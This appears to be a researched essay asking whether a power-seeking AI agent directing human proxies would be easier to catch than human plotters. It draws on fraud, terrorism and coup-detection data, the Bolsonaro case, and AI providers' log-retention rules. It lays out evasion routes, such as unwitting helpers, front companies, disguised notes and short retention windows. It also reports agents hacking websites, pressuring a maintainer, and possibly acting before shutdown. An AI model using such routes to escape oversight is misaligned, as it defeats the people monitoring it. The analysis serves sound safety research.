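# Would a bid for power directed by an AI be easier to detect than a human plot?

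## What does it mean to say that an AI's campaign would be easier to detect?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or code. People who study the risks of AI have long worried that an agent might try to gain power nobody authorized it to have. An AI without a body cannot guard a building or repair a power line, so it would need people for much of the work, and it might hire, persuade or deceive them. A proxy campaign is an effort of this kind in which an AI sets the goal and people carry out some or all of the steps. A human plot is a secret effort to gain power that people plan and direct, such as a coup conspiracy or a corruption scheme.

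Some people expect a proxy campaign to be easier to detect than a comparable human plot (the visibility claim). If they are right, banks, police and server logs already offer some protection against an AI whose goals have gone wrong, but if not, anyone who relies on those safeguards has a false sense of safety.

### One ministry, two campaigns

Suppose a country's energy ministry decides who may build power stations and data centres. Two army officers, a deputy minister and eight officials want to control the ministry. They meet on Sundays at a hunting lodge and leave their phones in their cars. A building contractor, who thinks he is buying goodwill, supplies cash. Over a year, the group moves friends into the appointments office, spreads rumours about the minister, and drafts a reorganisation that would route every licence through the deputy minister.

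Now suppose that an AI agent that writes energy market reports for a consultancy begins, without being asked, to pursue control of the same ministry. It registers a front company through an agency that never meets its clients. The company hires three consultants to design a reorganisation. A retired official receives a monthly fee to recommend candidates for senior posts and believes the money comes from foreign investors. An online group of four thousand people, most of them real and angry about their electricity bills, demands the minister's resignation. Control of the licences ends up in the same deputy minister's office, and the deputy minister takes all his advice from a firm he has never visited.

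The director is whoever sets the aim and gives the instructions. In one story this is the senior officer, and in the other it is the AI agent. A knowing participant understands the aim of the plot and so could reveal it. There are eleven knowing participants at the lodge, including the director. An unwitting participant does a task for the campaign without knowing its aim or who directs it, like the contractor, the consultants and nearly everyone in the online group.

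The retired official is a harder case. If he works out that the aim is to capture the ministry, he becomes a knowing participant, even though he still believes the foreign investors are behind it. He could expose the plot, but he would name the investors as its directors instead of the AI.

### Four ways of being caught

Catching a bid for power involves several events, which may not happen together. Detection means that someone able to act notices something is wrong. Recognition means that this person understands the signs are part of a bid for power. Attribution means tracing the activity to its true director. Someone must also stop the campaign in time.

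People can detect signs of a bid for power without recognizing what they are. A clerk at the front company's bank might notice that the company pays large fees but has no customers, and report it for suspected tax evasion. Her report then waits in a queue. Similarly, a gamekeeper might see the cars at the lodge every Sunday and assume that people are meeting to play cards.

It takes a better observer to recognise a plot, even without identifying who is behind it. Suppose a reporter sees that the reorganisation plan, the job candidates and the online group all serve the same goal, and publishes a story about an attempt to capture the ministry. Her readers now know that there is a plot, but she wrongly blames a foreign government. The minister expels two diplomats, while the AI agent directing the plot remains unidentified and continues to send invoices.

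Attribution can also come too late to help. Investigators may trace every payment back to the consultancy's AI agent, but only a month after the new officials have signed the licences. Attribution also comes too late in successful human coups, whose leaders usually reveal themselves on television after taking power.

These events also don't have to happen in a fixed order, and one can happen without the others. The company that runs the AI model may know from the start which system is writing to the ministry, and so know the director's identity, but take the letters for ordinary lobbying on behalf of a paying customer. Or the bank may close the front company's account over a missing document, and the campaign may end for lack of money without anyone learning that it existed.

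Some invented figures show why the distinction matters. Suppose people notice 90 per cent of proxy campaigns but understand what they are in only 20 per cent of those cases, while they notice 50 per cent of human plots and understand 80 per cent of those. They would then recognise 18 per cent of the proxy campaigns and 40 per cent of the human plots. The visibility claim would be literally true, but the AI would still escape recognition more often.

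### The grounds and the replies

Four grounds support the visibility claim:

- An AI acts through recorded channels. Email, web services and code can all leave logs that an investigator may later read.
- It must move money. Consultants, companies and servers cost something, and banks check both their customers and their customers' payments.
- Its developer may be watching. Many agents use a hosted model, which runs on its developer's or a provider's computers, where the company can record its use. (An open-weight model is different: anyone can download its files and run them without the developer seeing anything.)
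- It has no body. It cannot drive to the lodge, so it must ask people to do physical things, and each request gives somebody a chance to wonder who is asking.

Three replies oppose it:

- An AI could act so fast that the campaign is over before anyone who noticed it can respond.
- It could work at a scale no group of plotters could match, with many companies, accounts and conversations running at once.
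- It could keep its participants ignorant. People who do not know the plan cannot give it away.

### Easier than what?

The choice of which AI to compare with which human can accidentally decide the answer in advance. If a clumsy AI agent is compared with a veteran intelligence officer, the claim that the AI's campaign would be easier to detect seems obviously true. If the AI is the superintelligence imagined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the claim is false by definition. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) summarises the powers of that superintelligence, which include planning so well that it never attempts a takeover people might detect and stop. Evidence about banks or server logs could not change the result of that comparison.

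A fair comparison therefore assumes that the AI and the human director are equally skilled and have the same aim, because capturing one ministry's appointments office takes fewer people and less money than overthrowing a government. Both plots also have to take place in the same country and period. Reporters who are free to publish and banks that review their own alerts would hinder either director. Officers who plotted in 1965 carried no phones, and comparing their plot with one directed by an AI agent in 2026 would mostly measure sixty years of change in record-keeping.

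The officers of 2026 can use AI too. They might have a chatbot draft the reorganisation and run the online group. That would still be a human plot, because people set the aim, and it is the kind of AI-enabled coup that the research organisation Forethought has examined in a report. But the officers' drafts and messages would now be stored in the same sort of logs as the rogue agent's. Whether a proxy campaign is easier to detect than a human plot may therefore depend on whether the human plotters use AI.

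### Who has argued what

Nobody seems to have set out in full the claim that an AI's campaign would be easier to detect. Parts of it appear in essays on other questions, mostly whether an AI could take over at all, and those essays do not compare a campaign run through proxies with a human plot.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee came closest in 2023, when he argued in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* that intelligence alone does not bring control of the physical world. He gave the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible but could not build one himself. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, the resulting project employed tens of thousands of people, and President Truman ultimately decided whether to use the bomb. An AI with an idea for a new weapon would need the same kind of help, and Lee thought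 it would struggle to get it "while maintaining secrecy and control". People trust old friends more than strangers and are more easily persuaded in person than by email, but an AI has no friends and cannot meet anyone. Lee allowed that it might trick some gullible people into sending money, but it would need co-conspirators who help for months or years and hide the work from their families.

This is mainly an argument that the AI would fail to recruit helpers, and only secondarily that someone would notice it trying. It also assumes that the helpers know what they are helping with. The consultants in the ministry story have nothing to hide from their families, because as far as they know, they are working for an ordinary client.

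Lee still holds the underlying point about bodies. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debated when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing without human labour. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate was fifty years. He granted that a decade or more before then, an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, though he doubted that people would accept this. Until AI systems can do without human labour, an AI bent on power would have to work through people for at least some of what it needs. The visibility claim would therefore matter for perhaps ten years or less on Cotra's forecast, and for about fifty on Lee's.

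The closest thing to a defence of the ground about developers is the economist Robin Hanson's essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, from which Panickssery (2023) posted long extracts. Hanson discussed the fear that an AI might suddenly find a way to improve itself enormously, acquire radically different goals and turn on humanity. He put the probability of that at much less than one per cent because it requires several unlikely things at once, including that owners who "heavily test and monitor" very profitable AIs would fail to notice so great a change. His argument is about noticing new goals inside the AI before any campaign starts. It also assumes heavy monitoring, whereas the consultancy in the ministry story may check only that its market reports arrive on time.

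Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor touch on more of the grounds for expecting easier detection than anyone else. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat deception by AI as an engineering problem and point out that defenders can examine the insides of the system they suspect. They add that the value of doing so depends on the system's design and on investment in tools for reading it. They count financial controls and safety regulation among the layers of protection against an AI that acts against its developer's or user's intent, and mention that the use of proprietary models may be easier to monitor.

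The same essay also contains a good argument for the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who uses AI to trick a company's employee by email. Reading public profiles, picking a target and writing a persuasive message are each innocent on their own, and the harm comes from how the attacker combines them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safeguards inside the model cannot be the main defence against misuse. A developer who read the ministry campaign one request at a time would have much the same problem, because a request for a market analysis or a letter of recommendation would look innocent.

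*My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answers a scenario in which an AI secretly infects most of humanity with engineered pathogens. Buterin doubts that this could happen "without setting off alarms" in a world where sensors sequence unfamiliar viruses as they appear, and he objects that the scenario keeps improving the attacker's technology but not the defenders'. His argument is about detecting pathogens, not the plotters behind them. He is wary of watching for plotters, and would rather make the world harder to attack than have one dominant power watch everybody, partly because a powerful AI could turn such top-down defences to its own use. One condition of his optimism is that the local authorities in charge of physical security are not all puppets of the AI, but the ministry campaign is meant to put such puppets into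 office.

Karnofsky makes the clearest case against relying on detection. He assumes AIs with roughly human abilities, not superintelligence, whose strength comes from their numbers, several hundred million copies in his example. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that they coordinate against humanity. He guesses that people would see some warning signs but doubts that these would be enough, because in civil wars and revolutions, too, people go quickly from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance of winning together.

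Karnofsky's account of the middle of such a campaign is the most relevant to the ministry. The AIs would need a safe base for their servers, and human allies could rent or buy one for them. Since the base "would officially be human property", the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect and respond to. Even a single AI that had broken into a few servers might look from outside like some people renting computers for quantitative finance. In the Cold Takes scenario, the full scale and nature of the threat remain ambiguous even after outsiders work out that AIs at the base are gathering resources and behaving badly. In the terms above, people would have detected the activity and attributed it to AIs, but not recognised what it was. Karnofsky offers this as a sketch of what is possible, and gives no evidence on how often real investigators see through such arrangements.

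Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, share his alarm but focus on the weakness Lee pointed to. They write that until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, a rogue AI would have to rely on humans to act in the physical world and on human industry for energy and hardware. Because some people resist persuasion, every attempt to recruit someone risks "leaking part of the plan". This is about as close as writers who share this alarm come to conceding that an AI's campaign would be easier to detect.

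They then list ways around the problem. An AI could build up trust for a long time before using it, nudge someone who is already choosing between two options, or borrow the methods spies and criminals use to make their influence hard to trace. In a strict hierarchy, it would only need to win over the people at the top, such as the deputy minister who can sign licences and likes the advice he gets. Bengio and colleagues also note that an AI which expects its developer to shut it down or replace it might act at once and accept a high risk of discovery. A fair comparison would then be with officers who have heard that they will soon be arrested.

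Of the works in this group, only *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) directly compares people and AIs as suspects. It concerns insiders, meaning people or AI systems that betray an organisation that has trusted them with access. Paul Martin once ran the British government's centre for protective security, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They suggest that an AI insider "might be even harder to detect" than a human one because it works faster, takes in far more information, and may have been trained on every known insider case. They add that its strangeness could help to hide it. Strange behaviour in an employee usually attracts attention, but perhaps they mean that a security officer could notice an AI doing something odd and have no idea what it meant.

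Martin and Mercer offer these reasons without detection rates to support them. They are not surprised that few cases of AI insiders have been found, since nobody is actively looking for them. The human record is also incomplete, because the best human insiders may never be found.

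## How are human plots usually discovered?

The best figures on how human plots are discovered come from workplace fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, has spent thirty years collecting cases of people defrauding their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Most were far smaller than a coup, with a median loss of $104,000. But 45 per cent involved corruption, such as bribery or bid rigging, which takes much the same skills as capturing a ministry's licences.

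Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds. Internal auditors found 15 per cent, and managers reviewing their own departments found 13 per cent. Another 4 per cent came to light by accident. Automated monitoring of transactions and data found 3 per cent, and external auditors found 2 per cent.

Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent and suppliers 11 per cent. Tips from employees exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds, more than internal audit did. ACFE does not separate employees who took part in the scheme from those who only worked near it.

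The typical fraud had run for 12 months before anyone caught it. The median was 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees and 23 months for those by owners and executives. The officers at the hunting lodge, with a deputy minister on their side, needed a year to capture the ministry. If their plot had stayed hidden as long as a typical executive's fraud, they would probably have finished before anyone noticed.

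In the fraud data, the median duration is 12 months whether one person, two people or more took part. This is surprising because one would expect a secret to leak sooner when more people share it, and the physicist David Robert Grimes based a formula for leaks on that idea. Perhaps larger groups leak more but are also harder to catch, because they include the people whose job is to check on one another, and the two effects cancel out.

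Automated monitoring caught few frauds, but it caught them early, after a median of 7 months. This mildly supports the visibility claim, because an AI acts through the kind of records that such software reads. But a lack of software probably doesn't explain why monitoring caught so few. Across Asia, Africa, the Middle East, Latin America and Eastern Europe, about half of the victim organisations that ACFE studied analysed their data proactively, yet automated monitoring caught only between 1 and 4 per cent of the frauds in each region. Some of its alerts may have gone to auditors, who were then credited with detecting the fraud.

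### Terrorist plots

Fraudsters rarely want to seize power. Terrorists have political aims and face long prison sentences, so they have stronger reasons than fraudsters to keep quiet. Researchers have also recorded how police found out about them.

*The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2021. Police foiled about half of them in the planning stages, and for those the researchers recorded how police first learned of the plot. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Police, relatives or members of the public wholly or partly foiled 82 per cent of these, and the researchers recorded the main way they did so.

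| Route to discovery or disruption | Jensen and colleagues: mass-casualty plots | START: jihadist plots |
|---|---|---|
| Tip from the public | 33.0% | 13.8% |
| Tip from family or friends | 9.6% | 3.2% |
| Informant or undercover agent | 24.8% | 28.7% |
| Surveillance | 1.9% | 36.2% |
| Separate investigation | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Social media | 9.9% | no such category |
| Member of the group | 4.3% | no such category |
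| Tip from a bank | 0.2% | no such category |
| Intervention in the field | no such category | 12.8% |

The two studies' figures are fairly close for informants but far apart for surveillance. Part of the gap may come from what the researchers counted. If a neighbour reports a man and the FBI then listens to his calls for six months, one researcher could credit the neighbour and another the wiretap. The FBI also watched jihadists more closely than other extremists after 2001. The choice of figure matters a good deal because the visibility claim relies mostly on surveillance, and the claim looks stronger under START's figure than under the other study's.

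Tips from the public played an even larger role in a third dataset, from the RAND Corporation. Doug Irving describes the study, which covered 640 plots from 1995 to 2020 that each put at least four people in a public place at risk. Over half failed before anyone was hurt, two-thirds of them because a member of the public had tipped off the authorities. One tip came from a grandmother who had read her grandson's plan to put bombs under the bleachers at his school.

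Jensen and colleagues note that very few plots came to light because a conspirator reported the others. Most of the tips came from people who had overheard something, seen something odd or known the plotter for years. This complicates the argument that an AI could protect itself by keeping its participants ignorant, since participants who know about a plot seldom report it anyway.

Plotters do give themselves away when they look for help. In the same data, plots whose members recruited others were markedly less likely to succeed, and the presence of an informant cut the chance of success by more than 90 per cent. Plotters with denser social networks did better, possibly because they could rely on people they already knew. START could establish when 114 of the plots were discovered, and 61 of those were discovered while the plotters were still only communicating their intentions.

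In START's data, only 14 per cent of plots came from people who had no outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with fellow plotters, but 63 per cent of those classed as definite or possible loners had some success. Like these loners, the AI agent in the ministry story has no need to tell anyone its aim, but it needs dozens of people to carry it out.

### Coup plots

A coup is much closer to what a power-seeking AI would attempt, but the data on how coup plots come to light are much worse. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026. In 472 of them the plotters took power, in 408 they tried and failed, and 281 were conspiracies thwarted before the plotters could act. So the plotters acted in about three-quarters of the recorded cases. Some of those plots may still have been detected, since a president may hear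 rumours of a coup and be unable to stop it.

Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015*, divide coups into successful, attempted, plotted and merely alleged. They are confident that they have all the successful ones, fairly confident about the attempts, and doubtful about the plots. Governments often allege a plot to justify repressing their opponents, so some of the plots in such a list never existed. Other plots are missing because a government dealt with them quietly.

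Neither project breaks down coup plots by how they were discovered, as has been done for terrorism. The Cline Center codes how an event ended, what kind of people started it and what happened to the deposed leader. Marshall and Marshall record the date, the leader, the outcome and the number of deaths, but not how the government learned of the plot. Nobody can therefore say what share of coup plots fail because of informants, tips or surveillance, and any percentage given for coups probably comes from research on terrorism or fraud.

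### Brazil, 2022–23

We therefore have to rely on individual cases, and the best documented recent one is from Brazil. The Cline Center first classified it as an attempted coup and later as a conspiracy.

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election of October 2022 to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. According to the Associated Press article *How Brazilian police say Bolsonaro plotted a coup to stay in office*, police said that he and his allies tried to keep him in power by spreading distrust of the voting system, drafting a decree to make their plan look legal, pressing the heads of the armed forces to join in, and inciting a riot in the capital. The riot took place on 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office. Bolsonaro denied plotting a coup, but the Supreme Court convicted him in September 2025 by four votes to one.

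The most important conversations took place face to face. Bolsonaro needed the armed forces, and in the weeks after the election he met their commanders and put his proposal to them. The navy's commander was willing to support it, but the commanders of the army and the air force refused. In the terms used earlier, the two who refused had detected, recognised and attributed the plot before the end of 2022. Neither seems to have gone to the police. The public learned of their accounts only in March 2024, after investigators had questioned them.

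Police first found a draft decree for "correcting" the election result when they searched the home of Anderson Torres, Bolsonaro's former justice minister, after the riot. In May 2023 they arrested Bolsonaro's aide, Lieutenant Colonel Mauro Cid, over an unrelated scheme to falsify Covid vaccination records, and took his phone. In June, Al Jazeera's *Report alleges 'coup' documents found on Bolsonaro aide's phone* described files reportedly recovered from it. The files set out a state of siege, an "intervener" to take charge of the armed forces, and the possible removal of Supreme Court judges.

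Cid agreed to cooperate that September. In February 2024, police raided former ministers and officers, relying partly on a video, found on Cid's computer, of Bolsonaro's July 2022 meeting with his ministers. Messages also supported the account of the decree. In one exchange, described in Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's Federal Police say data prove that Bolsonaro edited coupist judicial minutes* (2024), Cid told the army commander that Bolsonaro was under pressure to take stronger measures, and later that Bolsonaro had shortened the decree. Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court judge who authorised the raids, wrote that Bolsonaro had kept the decree's order to arrest Moraes.

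Cid also gave investigators information that was not on any phone. He told them that General Walter Braga Netto, Bolsonaro's running mate, had handed over cash for the operation in a wine bag. Braga Netto denied it. Without Cid, investigators would probably not have learned of the alleged payment, since cash leaves no bank record and the plotters were unlikely to have kept a written one.

The alleged plan to kill Lula, his vice-president and Moraes took longer to emerge than the rest of the plot. Police moved against special forces soldiers and a federal police officer over it in November 2024, almost two years after the riot. A week later, the court unsealed an 884-page police report (Savarese and Hughes, 2024, *Brazil's Bolsonaro planned and participated in a 2022 coup plot*). The report drew on search warrants, wiretaps, financial records and plea-bargain testimony, according to Reuters'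 *Bolsonaro involved in 2022 coup plot*. In May 2025, Agência Brasil (2025) reported on voice notes that the accused police officer had sent between December 2022 and January 2023. The officer had worked on security around Lula's hotel and was suspected of leaking the arrangements.

People plotting a coup, some of them with special forces training, drafted decrees on computers, discussed them in messages and sent voice notes. Deleting this evidence might not have protected them. In a later obstruction of justice case, police relied on messages that Bolsonaro's circle had deleted, according to Brasil de Fato's *Asylum plea for Milei, wives' bank accounts and angry insults* (2025). Human plotters also use recorded channels, so an AI's use of them sets it apart less than the visibility claim assumes.

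Most of these records existed by December 2022, but the police obtained them only after the riot, when they had a reason to search homes and seize phones. The records were excellent evidence of who was responsible, but they came too late to help prevent the coup. As far as anyone can tell, it failed because two commanders refused to go along with it.

### The plots nobody found

All these figures cover only plots that came to light, so they don't show what share of all plots each method of detection catches. Suppose a country has 1,000 secret schemes and investigators find 100 of them, 43 through tips. A study of those 100 would correctly report that tips account for 43 per cent of discoveries, but tips would have caught only about 4 per cent of all schemes. If the country had only 125 schemes and investigators still found 100, 43 through tips, the study would report the same 43 per cent,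 even though tips would have caught about a third of all schemes.

The missing plots are also likely to differ from the ones in the tables. A plotter who tells other people about the plot is more likely to be caught through a tip, and so to appear in the data, than one who tells nobody. Tips would then look important partly because talkative plotters are more likely to be caught. The typical duration of twelve months has the same problem, because it covers only frauds that someone eventually found. Some others presumably continue undetected until the culprit retires.

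ACFE's selection rules narrow the sample further. It asked each examiner about the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted the case only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. These rules are sensible for studying fraud, but they exclude every case in which investigators noticed the theft and never identified the thief. The data therefore cannot show how often investigators fail to identify the culprit, which may be the most important figure in the case of an AI hiding behind a front company.

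In a study of American terrorist plots from 1999 to 2009, discussed in The American Prospect, observations by police or the public exposed more than 80 per cent of the foiled plots, and intelligence reports supplied the first clue in 19 per cent. The main worry about these figures is secrecy, because the study could count only unclassified cases, as the magazine pointed out. Spies who stop a plot by reading someone's email may prefer that nobody hears of it, so surveillance could deserve more credit than it gets.

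Informants may get too much credit in tables of foiled plots, because some of the danger counted is danger they helped to create. Of the START plots discovered when the plotters first communicated their intentions, the authorities let 12 run to the final stage. In most of these, undercover officers supplied fake weapons and waited for the suspect to use them. Some of those suspects might never have managed a plot on their own.

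The baseline still has some value, but the claim that most plots come out because somebody talks applies only to exposed plots. Nobody knows whether human plotters usually get caught. If most of them escape, an AI's campaign could be easier to detect than a human plot and still have a good chance of going unnoticed.

### What an AI director would have to avoid

Some of the ways human plotters are exposed would not apply to an AI. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reports that 84 per cent of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign, and its list includes refusing to take holidays and being unusually close to a supplier. Nobody would find it odd that an AI agent never takes a holiday. An AI also has no relatives who might discover its plans by reading a diary.

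The people around the AI's helpers are harder to avoid. The retired official who recommends candidates has a wife, former colleagues and perhaps an accountant, and any of them might wonder why a foreign investor pays him so much for so little work. To escape notice better than human plotters do, the AI would have to spend a year or more giving each helper only tasks that look ordinary to everyone nearby. It would also have to be careful about whom it approached, because an informant can answer an advertisement.

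Police seized Cid's phone over vaccination records and found plans for a coup. The AI agent might be discovered in a similar way if a billing dispute led someone at the consultancy to read six months of its logs. An AI director would need to keep evidence of its aim out of any place that people might search for unrelated reasons, or make what they found there look like routine work.

Finally, it would have to avoid depending on anyone who could refuse. Bolsonaro could not take power without the army, so he had to tell its commander what he wanted. The deputy minister in the ministry story only has to keep taking the advice of a firm he has never visited, so he has never had to agree to a plot.

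## Does everything an AI does leave a record?

People who expect an AI's bid for power to be easier to detect than a human plot argue that every instruction an AI gives comes out of one computer and travels through others, and any of them could record it. An AI could not have handed over cash in a wine bag, as General Braga Netto allegedly did in Brazil, or taken the army's commander aside to ask quietly for his support.

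Using the telephone would not let the AI avoid leaving a record. When two officers talk by phone, usually nobody records what they say. But an AI has to generate its half of the call on a computer, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, may by default keep the content of live voice sessions for up to 30 days, as it may with text.

AI agents have also been careless so far. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An opinion piece in ThePrint called them "downright loud" because Hugging Face had noticed more than 17,000 actions and queries.

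Still, a computer that could record an instruction may not do so. A record helps only if it still exists when someone has a reason to look, and if that person understands it.

### One errand, five possible records

Suppose the AI agent in the ministry story wants printed copies of its reorganisation plan on the ministry's front desk before a meeting. It hires a student through an online marketplace for odd jobs and emails him, asking him to collect a box from the print shop and hand it in before noon. Five parties may hold a record of that message or of the work that produced it.

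| Who may hold a record | What it may contain | How long it lasts | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The agent's instructions and the text it produced | Often up to 30 days, but from no time at all to two years | Approved reviewers, or nobody at the provider |
| Agent operator (the consultancy) | The agent's transcripts, notes and files | As long as the consultancy likes | The consultancy's staff |
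| Email service | The message, both addresses and the time | Depends on the service and on what the users delete | Both account holders, and police with a court order |
| Marketplace | The job advert, both accounts and any messages on the site | Depends on the marketplace | Its staff, most likely after a complaint |
| The student | The message | Until he deletes it | The student and anyone he shows it to |

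Only the student is certain to read the message. If each of the other four independently had a one in ten chance of reading it, there would be about a 34 per cent chance that at least one of them did. That person would learn that a box of paper needed delivering. Any evidence of what the box is for is probably with the provider and the consultancy, because the agent has no reason to explain its aim to an email service or a cyclist.

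Recipients sometimes see through a message. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one test 122 times, and in 10 runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, the agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer spotted the code and refused it. But unlike the student, whose job is to carry what the agent sends, the maintainer was responsible for inspecting it.

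### What the model's provider keeps

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include a customer's prompts and the model's responses, for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if required by law or if needed to protect someone from harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also deletes most business customers' API requests and the responses within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* If Anthropic's automated safety checks flag a conversation as breaking its rules, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the scores from those checks for up to seven.

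The ministry campaign takes a year. If investigators arrived at the end of it, a provider on these terms would have only about the last month of the agent's work, unless something suspicious had been flagged earlier. The Brazilian police seized Cid's phone about four months after the riot, when a thirty-day log would no longer have covered the riot or anything before it.

Some customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider stores no prompts or responses after answering a request. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety checks under these contracts, and it may keep the text of anything those checks flag. OpenAI can suspend zero retention for a customer when it needs to investigate a severe risk, but it must first notify the customer in writing, and an AI agent that sorts the customer's email might read that notice before any person does.

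In June 2026, Anthropic began to require that conversations with its most capable models be kept for 30 days, including those of customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, such as a spying campaign, becomes visible only when software can compare many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do.

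Many regulated businesses found this hard to accept, and both companies have since designed ways to monitor customers without reading their text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can keep the logs in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software looks for patterns in the logs and sends any warning to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but its staff cannot see the conversation behind it.

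These systems are better than checking each request separately and then discarding it, but they leave the investigation to the organisation whose agent may be misbehaving. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer now has to staff the queue of alerts. A large bank has people for that. The consultancy in the ministry story is probably too small to get such a contract, but if it had one, the warning about its agent would go to people who check only that the market reports arrive on time.

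### Notes, and models that nobody hosts

The consultancy itself may hold the most revealing record. An AI model has no memory of earlier sessions unless something saves its work, so an agent running a year-long campaign needs notes on whom it has hired, what it told them and what it plans to do next. The officers at the lodge can remember all this without writing it down.

How long such notes survive depends on the product, as Anthropic's *API and data retention* shows. If Anthropic hosts the agent, it keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. A memory tool saves notes on the customer's own system, where the customer decides how long to keep them. For organisations that use its compliance service, Anthropic stores transcripts of sessions run on employees' computers for six years by default. An agent with access to its own files might delete some of these records or disguise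 its notes as market research. But it has to be able to find and understand the notes later, and an investigator might be able to do the same.

The developer of an open-weight model has no log of what it does on other people's computers. Whoever controls the computer decides what records to keep, and that may be the AI itself if it has gained control of a rented server. The company renting out the server would probably know who opened the account and how much data moved in and out, but not what the model was working on.

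The AI could then plan in private, but it would still have to communicate through other people's systems. The email service, the marketplace and the student would have the same records of the errand as before.

### The European Union's logging rules

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they worked. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires companies that provide these systems to keep any of the resulting logs they control for at least six months. According to a guide by the software vendor Flux Point Studios, the same minimum applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

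These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have to meet EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

Six months of logs would cover half of the ministry campaign, far more than thirty days would. But the law mostly classifies a system by the purpose its provider intended. Nobody intended this agent, which writes energy market reports, to capture a ministry, so it is probably not a high-risk system.

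Even a system that complied might record the wrong things. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs tend to cover inputs, outputs, times and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what to whom. In a proxy campaign, an investigator would mainly want to know the chain of delegation. A log might show that the agent emailed a student at 10.14 on Tuesday but omit that nobody at the consultancy had asked it to.

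### Thirty thousand scans

Retention rules only limit what investigators could find. In 2026, outsiders could see how long records of AI agents can remain public before anyone understands them.

The website urlquery.net visits web addresses that people submit, checks them for security threats, and makes many of the resulting reports public. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from AI agents. They conclude that agents were using the service to get around limits on their internet access. Most of the agents seem to have been looking up statistics.

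Three times, agents that had failed to get data by ordinary means tried to break into the website that held it. They targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, Data USA (a platform for American public statistics) on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. Cable and colleagues found no sign that any of these small attempts succeeded, but they could not rule out successes elsewhere, because the public scans record only part of what the agents did.

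They link the Data USA and Australian attempts to a swarm, a large group of agents working at the same time, because the targets, tactics and timing match. OpenAI has confirmed that the swarm was its own. They do not directly link the New Mexico attempt to the swarm. But thousands of other scans sought data from many of the same sources as the swarm, and this traffic collapsed on the same day as the swarm's activity on a public wiki.

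They are also more confident about some dates than others. They have good evidence of agents from 6 March 2026, when one was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics and tried more elaborate methods each time it failed. For November 2025 they have only bursts of simpler requests, some of them for theme park figures, and they are less sure that the same agents made them. The latest similar activity in the study is from 16 September.

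When the study came out on 23 September, the March scans had been public for more than six months and the New Mexico ones for about four. Someone may have noticed them earlier and kept quiet, but nobody seems to have reported them. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, raises the possibility that OpenAI was unaware of how much its agents had done.

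Once people knew what to look for, they quickly found more traces. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used the wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Within hours, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing other sites where agents had posted, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the other agents used. A volunteer group he belongs to says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

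This supports the visibility claim better than the mere existence of records does. If one AI runs dozens of front companies and writes all their letters, an investigator who understands one company might find the others by their similar habits. But a skilled AI could vary its style, and the agents on the wiki may not have been trying to hide.

### Reading the record is not enough

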